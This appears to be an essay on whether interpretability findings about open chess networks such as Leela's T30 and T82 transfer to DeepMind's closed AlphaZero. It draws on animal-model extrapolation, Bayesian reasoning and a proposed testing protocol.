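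No one has searched a chess network this thoroughly, so the problem may be smaller or larger there. Still, two teams could explain the same network in incompatible ways, and each explanation could pass its own team's tests. To find out whether an open reproduction and a closed original share a mechanism, researchers would have to test the same explanations on both, rather than compare the conclusions of separate studies.

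### Solutions that Leela finds and then overrides

Networks that play different moves can also share a mechanism. The best evidence comes from T82, the Leela transformer in which Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found the move T82 would choose after each of its 15 layers by switching off the contributions of all later layers. Its rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last, then jumped to 2268 with the full network.

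In 8,648 positions, T82 ranked the right move first in an earlier layer but chose a different one in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected the puzzles using the same criteria that gave 23,601 solved positions, and also required T82 to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but T82 usually preferred a quiet move.

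Look-ahead could have failed in these positions, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on them. As in the solved puzzles, the square where the solution's third move (the player's second) would land strongly affected the probability of the correct first move. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the one connection that carries this information back to the first move had a larger effect than removing the attention head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

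Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers push the network towards safe play. To test this, they altered T82's activations just before the final layer to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. T82 then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had used, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

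The altered and unaltered networks run identically until just before the last layer, but they get different results on 648 of 10,000 puzzles. So if AlphaZero and an open network disagreed about a sacrifice, they could still have the same look-ahead and differ only in how much weight they give to safety.

However, the safety preference may not explain the whole recovery. With the same change, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that T82 had not solved at any layer. The change may therefore make the network favour attacking moves in general, which helps with puzzles even when there is no hidden solution to recover.

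The training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the right answer. They think such positions almost never came up in training. The engine finds the solutions if it searches long enough, so AlphaZero's published moves would probably not reveal an override of this kind.

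Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause only in T82. It is unknown whether AlphaZero has them.

### When similar behaviour is good evidence

Adding positions to a test helps little if the rival mechanisms choose the same move in nearly all of them. Suppose two mechanisms choose different moves in one position out of 1,000. AlphaZero's 220 published games provide about 5,500 usable positions, so only five or six would help to decide between the mechanisms. Move agreement would differ by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the standard error. A hundred positions in which the two mechanisms disagree would be much more informative.

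To choose such positions, a tester needs to know the rival computations. Zhong and colleagues could separate Clock from Pizza because they had worked out a formula for each, and McCoy and colleagues had a specific shortcut in mind. To test for look-ahead, a tester could use pairs of positions like Jenner's, in which a small change to the board makes a winning sacrifice fail, and check whether the network still plays the sacrifice. T82's forgotten puzzles complicate this test because they show that a network can look ahead and still reject a sound sacrifice. The tester should therefore measure how much the prior for the sacrifice falls, as well as whether the top move changes.

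A varied set of positions may also expose a difference that nobody thought to look for. The set should include rare positions, such as ring-shaped groups in Go, because training has the least influence there.

The training method and the architecture also limit which solutions a network is likely to learn. In small experiments with up to 20 seeds per size, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, although this may not hold for chess networks. If T30 and T82 played equally like AlphaZero, T30's similarity would be better evidence of a shared computation, because its design is closer to AlphaZero's. The evidence would be strongest for abilities that almost every training game rewards, such as noticing a check, and weakest for rare sacrifices.

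## How much similarity a transferred finding needs

When Hammersborg and Strümke probed T30, they could check their results against DeepMind's own study of AlphaZero. Most findings about open networks have no such counterpart. A researcher who wants to assert one of them of AlphaZero has to argue from similarity, and the argument has three premises:

1. The open reproduction behaves like the closed original to some measured degree.
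2. The open reproduction has an internal feature F.
3. Agents that are this similar share F.

If all three premises are true, the closed original also has F. Outsiders can measure behavioural similarity from published outputs and find F by studying the open network. Neither step shows whether similar agents share F, so most of the uncertainty is in the third premise.

Medical researchers use the same argument when they infer from animals to humans. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, set three conditions for it. The shared properties must be causal, they must be causally connected to the property being inferred, and the two systems must not differ in any way that affects that property. By this standard, many behavioural matches between AlphaZero and Leela are weak evidence that a finding transfers. For example, a shared tendency to play the Berlin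 Defence has no obvious causal connection to whether a network represents a threat to its queen.

### Behaviour or a shared training method

One argument for the third premise is that networks that play alike probably compute alike. LaFollette and Shanks call this kind of inference the modeller's functional fallacy. The lungs of birds and mammals both fully oxygenate the blood, but air flows in one direction through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's. Pigs and humans can both break down phenol, but pigs do so almost entirely through one chemical reaction that accounts for only 12% of the process in humans.

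*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two small networks, one with internal feedback loops and one without, produce outputs with exactly the same probabilities for every input after a fixed delay. No number of tests on those outputs can distinguish the networks, but a recording of a single internal unit favours the right one by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The study constructs the two networks to match, so they do not show how common such pairs are among chess networks.

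In theory, behaviour can be enough to show that two networks have similar representations, if outsiders have move probabilities and not just moves. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, but they also defined a stricter distance that does. If two networks are within a distance ε of each other, the dissimilarity of their final representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 256 dimensions, a distance of 0.001 still allows a dissimilarity of up to 0.51, so the networks' priors would have to be extremely close for the guarantee to be useful.

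The other reason to accept the third premise is a shared training method. Networks with the same design that learned the same game in the same way may have learned the same things. AlphaZero's training runs support this for concepts that probes can read. Different runs preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez, but the probed concepts developed in much the same way in both of the runs that McGrath and colleagues tested. Two networks therefore probably don't need to agree closely on openings to share these concepts.

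Shared training can also mislead. LaFollette and Shanks describe a phylogenetic fallacy of assuming that close relatives have the same mechanisms. Rats and mice are close relatives, but tests of whether a chemical causes cancer gave the same result in both species for only 70% of substances. For cancer at a specific site in the body, the figure was 51%.

A record of successful transfers would help if it included findings like the new one. LaFollette and Shanks point out that if most of the chemicals known to affect rats and humans alike belonged to one chemical family, the record would be little evidence about other families. Hammersborg and Strümke found eight concepts in T30, most of them basic, which supports transferring another basic concept but gives little support for transferring look-ahead.

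Unlike biologists, AI researchers can create more relatives. Suppose they train n open networks from different seeds and find F in k of them. If they had no prior idea how common F is, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that another run of the same kind has it:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Five successes in five runs give 6/7, or 86%, and 20 in 20 give 21/22, or 95%. AlphaZero may differ from these runs in more than its seed, because the volunteers who built Leela had to guess some of DeepMind's settings. Researchers should therefore vary the doubtful settings as well as the seed. If F appears whatever the search constant, not knowing AlphaZero's constant is no longer a reason to doubt the transfer. These runs would take a lot of compute with full-size chess networks, so researchers might have to use smaller ones and accept some doubt about whether the result holds at full size.

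### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks have a more general objection. To rule out relevant differences between animals and humans, researchers would have to run tests on humans, and animal experiments are supposed to make those tests unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In chess, researchers would seem to need to examine AlphaZero's tenth block to establish that T30's is a good guide to it, but if they could do that, they would not need T30.

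Findings should not be assumed to transfer by default, even when there is no known reason why they would not. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott explains why in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. The less people know about two systems, the fewer differences they can name, so under such a default, ignorance would make the transfer easier to justify. For example, someone who had never read DeepMind's papers would have a stronger case for treating Leela as AlphaZero than someone who had.

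Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the system they can study. They then compare it with the other system only at the stages where an important difference is likely.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically feed the poison to volunteers, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process it. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of mutation as the livers of rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better model for humans, without having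 traced the whole process in a human body.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a late stage can be enough. Write the process as

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

where C is exposure to the poison, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are intermediate stages. Suppose the two species probably differ at Z or E, and every effect on Y has to pass through E. If exposure changes E in both species, any difference at Z has not stopped the effect, so the researchers do not need to examine Z.

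In an AlphaZero-type agent, the corresponding process is

position → early blocks → later blocks → prior → search → move

Suppose researchers find that T30 uses its own follow-up move to choose its first move, as the Leela transformer T82 does. This can directly affect the network's preferred move only through the prior. Using pairs of positions like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers could measure how far the prior for the first move falls when one small change to the position ruins the follow-up. If AlphaZero's prior fell as far as T30's, its network would probably also be taking the follow-up into account, however its intermediate blocks worked.

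Outsiders cannot complete this test because only DeepMind could run AlphaZero on the pairs. The published moves are a poor substitute, since AlphaZero chose them after long searches.

Even a successful test would support the claim that AlphaZero's network takes account of its follow-up move, but not the claim that its tenth block carries the information, because several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, raises this objection to Steel's method, which shows that a cause has an effect in the target, but not how it produces that effect.

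Khosrowi adds that the method needs some evidence about the target's own mechanism. The aflatoxin researchers had human cells to experiment on. The nearest equivalent for AlphaZero is the internal results DeepMind has published, which cover some stages of the computation in some detail.

Khosrowi also distinguishes explaining an effect already observed from predicting the effect of something new. If nobody in a region has ever received a mosquito net, the region's health records cannot show whether people there would hang the nets properly. Similarly, AlphaZero's games may contain traces of the mechanism behind the moves it played, but they provide little evidence of how it would behave in a type of position that never arose.

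### Five kinds of claim

How much similarity a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. Trott proposes asking separately whether two components do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit in the same place, interact with the same other parts, and correspond to the same region of the space of possible weights. Two networks can match on one of these and differ on another.

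The following scale is a proposal in the same spirit, not an established standard. It ranks claims by how much evidence they need, from least to most.

| Claim about the closed original | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A concept can be decoded | A probe can read whether the queen is under threat | The same result in several open runs, with controls |
| A kind of mechanism exists | The network uses its follow-up move to choose its first | Interventions in open networks of more than one design, and a test of the original's outputs |
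| It sits in a given layer or head | The follow-up matters most in the tenth block | The same location across many seeds of the original's architecture |
| It has a given strength | Removing it halves the probability of the right move | A narrow range across open runs, and preferably a measurement in the original |
| The agent pursues a given goal | The agent values safety for its own sake | The original's choices where rival goals lead to different moves |

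A probe can decode the same concept from two networks that behave very differently. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict what will happen in a simulated environment so that an agent can plan in it. The environment was two rooms joined by a door. A probe of Singh's version recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.9988, compared with 0.996 in the original study. Probes did almost as well in training runs where the network's predictor never learned to predict properly.

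Behavioural similarity therefore does not matter much for this kind of claim, but the claim is also modest. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), networks that recognise handwritten digits differed in their internal circuits and in how well they coped with unfamiliar images, even when their decoding scores matched.

To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. If a queen under attack is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so a tester cannot change one concept without changing the other. Researchers can change the network's activations instead, but the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and the later layers may then respond incoherently.

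Finding look-ahead in T30 as well as T82 would meet the requirement for more than one design. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more formal way to compare mechanisms. It proves upper and lower bounds that connect the similarity of two networks' representations to whether the same explanation fits both. Calculating that similarity requires activations from both networks, so outsiders cannot apply the method to AlphaZero.

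**Location.** Trott tested how well timing and position carry over between seeds, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the word or word fragment immediately before the current one. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions varied more, even though these heads are a simple component. In the smallest models, they formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, not their effect on the output.

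The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as is the numbering of channels in AlphaZero's blocks, so a claim about "head 12" or a particular numbered channel cannot transfer to an independently trained network. A claim that something happens in the middle third of the network is more likely to hold than a claim about the tenth block. A few findings hold for every network with the same architecture. For example, no network of AlphaZero's design can detect a check from across the board in its first layer.

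Singh's reproduction shows why the size of an effect may not transfer. Singh fixed the list of test episodes in advance and found that the agent's success rate was 39.1 percentage points higher when the goal was in the same room than when it was equally far away in the other room. The probability of such a result by chance was about one in 30 million. But the advantage fell to 12.7 points after a change in how the code scaled the agent's actions, and on another checkpoint it was −6.4 points. The probability calculation accounted for variation between episodes in one network but left out variation between networks.

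Sometimes a finding transfers better as a bound than as an exact number. According to Trott's review, aflatoxin left fewer traces on DNA in rats than in human cells, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in humans.

For AlphaZero, outsiders can study one kind of strength at the output. McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's evaluation from six of Stockfish's concepts with the formula

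v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c contains the six scores, each divided by its standard deviation so that their weights w are comparable, and b is a constant. The weight on material grew from training step 16,000, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility grew from step 32,000. Imbalance between piece types contributed almost nothing. Outsiders could fit the same formula to T30 and compare its weights with DeepMind's plots. A match would support a claim about how strongly AlphaZero's evaluation depends on king safety, but not one about the strength of any component inside the network.

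**Goals.** We don't need Leela to show that AlphaZero plays to win, because DeepMind trained it on the results of its games. Goals beyond the training objective, such as T82's apparent preference for safe moves, are harder to establish. In most positions a safe king also helps to win, so an agent that values safety for its own sake would choose the same move as one that values only winning. A tester would need positions where the two goals conflict, and these may be rare in AlphaZero's published games.

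*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) warns that a similarity measured on one set of inputs may not hold on unfamiliar ones. It proposes comparing weights instead, which avoids choosing inputs. This method needs both networks' weights and works only for networks with a special mathematical structure, so it cannot show what AlphaZero values.

The order of the first steps on this scale is better justified than the position of the last. A claim about where a mechanism sits implies that the mechanism exists, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that it exists. Claims about goals have no logically fixed place on the scale, because two agents could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They come last because evidence for them is the hardest to obtain.

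### What a match is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a behavioural match should raise confidence that the closed original has F. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter examine this approach for hypotheses that nobody can test directly, building on work by Dardashti and colleagues. In its simplest form,

P(F | match) = P(match | F) · P(F) / [P(match | F) · P(F) + P(match | not F) · P(not F)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have found look-ahead in T30 and, based on the shared training method, estimate a probability of 0.6 that AlphaZero has it too. They consider two tests. One checks whether the agents choose similar moves in ordinary positions, and the other uses pairs of positions designed to detect look-ahead.

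| Test | Chance of a match if AlphaZero has F | Chance of a match if it does not | Probability of F after a match | Probability of F after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Designed pairs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

After a match, the calculation gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28) = 0.66 for the ordinary positions and 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86 for the designed pairs. The ordinary test is more likely to produce a match, but a match there is weaker evidence because the researchers would probably have seen one anyway.

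The ratio of the two chances determines how much evidence a match provides. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, for the ordinary positions and 4 for the designed pairs. Six independent matches on ordinary positions would be needed to outweigh one match on the designed pairs. More moves from the same games would not count as independent matches.

Animal testing provides an example of a ratio close to 1. LaFollette and Shanks discuss the claim that all of the roughly 30 substances known to cause cancer in humans also do so in rats at high doses. But in one study, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 substances that probably do not cause cancer in humans. With these figures the ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so a positive result in rats would raise a probability of 0.6 only to 0.61.

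The starting probability also matters. If the claim were that look-ahead occurs in AlphaZero's tenth block, 0.2 might be a more reasonable starting probability than 0.6. A match with a ratio of 4 would then raise the probability only to 0.5. In practice the ratio would probably be smaller, because the designed pairs test whether look-ahead occurs, not where it occurs.

Researchers can estimate the chance of a match when F is present by testing other open networks that have F. To estimate the chance when F is absent, they can switch F off in an open network, much as Jenner and colleagues removed single connections in T82, and count how often the altered network still passes. If it passes 70% of the time, the test is a poor one, and they can find this out before they test the closed original.

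### A protocol for transferring a finding

The following protocol is also a proposal. Because AlphaZero is closed, outsiders can't fully carry out almost any of the steps, but they can do enough of each to improve on a general claim that the agents are similar.

1. **Match the architecture, then the strength.** Khosrowi distinguishes differences in the values of variables, in the size of their effects and in the structure of the mechanism. Correcting for the first kind helps only if the other two are small. Likewise, matching playing strength is of limited use if the networks have different designs, which favours T30 over T82. Researchers should also list every known setting and mark it as matching, different or unknown. Singh did this for 40 elements of LeWorldModel, and 24 matched exactly. The four differences that mattered most did not appear in any configuration file, and Singh found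 them only by reading the original code. Outsiders cannot read AlphaZero's training code, so some entries will have to stay unknown.

2. **Place the agreement score between the two baselines.** The lower one comes from an unrelated engine and the upper one from two training runs, which for AlphaZero have to be runs of an open system. The tester should fix the settings beforehand, because they can decide the result. With the same released weights, LeWorldModel reached 84% of its goals under one published set of test conditions and 14% under another.

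3. **Compare errors.** The tester should look for mistakes that the two agents share and unrelated engines of similar strength avoid. Without AlphaZero's answers to individual puzzles, outsiders can use only the mistakes in its published games, including its losses to Stockfish.

4. **Derive a prediction from F and test it on the original's published outputs.** The researchers should write the prediction down first and choose one that would probably fail if F were absent. The Sokoban agent offers a good example, because its internal planning predicts that DeepMind's original should sometimes walk in circles before a push it cannot undo. There is a partial precedent in chess. Analysts of AlphaZero's games had suggested that it judges material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8, and McGrath and colleagues later found that Stockfish's imbalance score becomes hard to read in AlphaZero's later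 blocks. Someone who had first found this pattern in T30 could have looked for its effects in the published games. Where a prediction concerns priors in new positions, outsiders have to stop here unless DeepMind runs the test.

5. **State the remaining doubt.** The final claim should name its type, its probability and the step that contributes most to the uncertainty. Suppose T30 turned out to have look-ahead, DeepMind ran the designed pairs, and AlphaZero matched. With the invented ratio of 4 and a starting probability between 0.4 and 0.6, researchers could say that AlphaZero's network probably looks ahead, with a probability between 0.73 and 0.86, and that its location is unknown. Without DeepMind's help, the probability would stay between 0.4 and 0.6, apart from any evidence in the published games. The finding would then be what LaFollette and Shanks call a source of hypotheses, which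 tells DeepMind what to look for in AlphaZero but is not a test of whether it is there.
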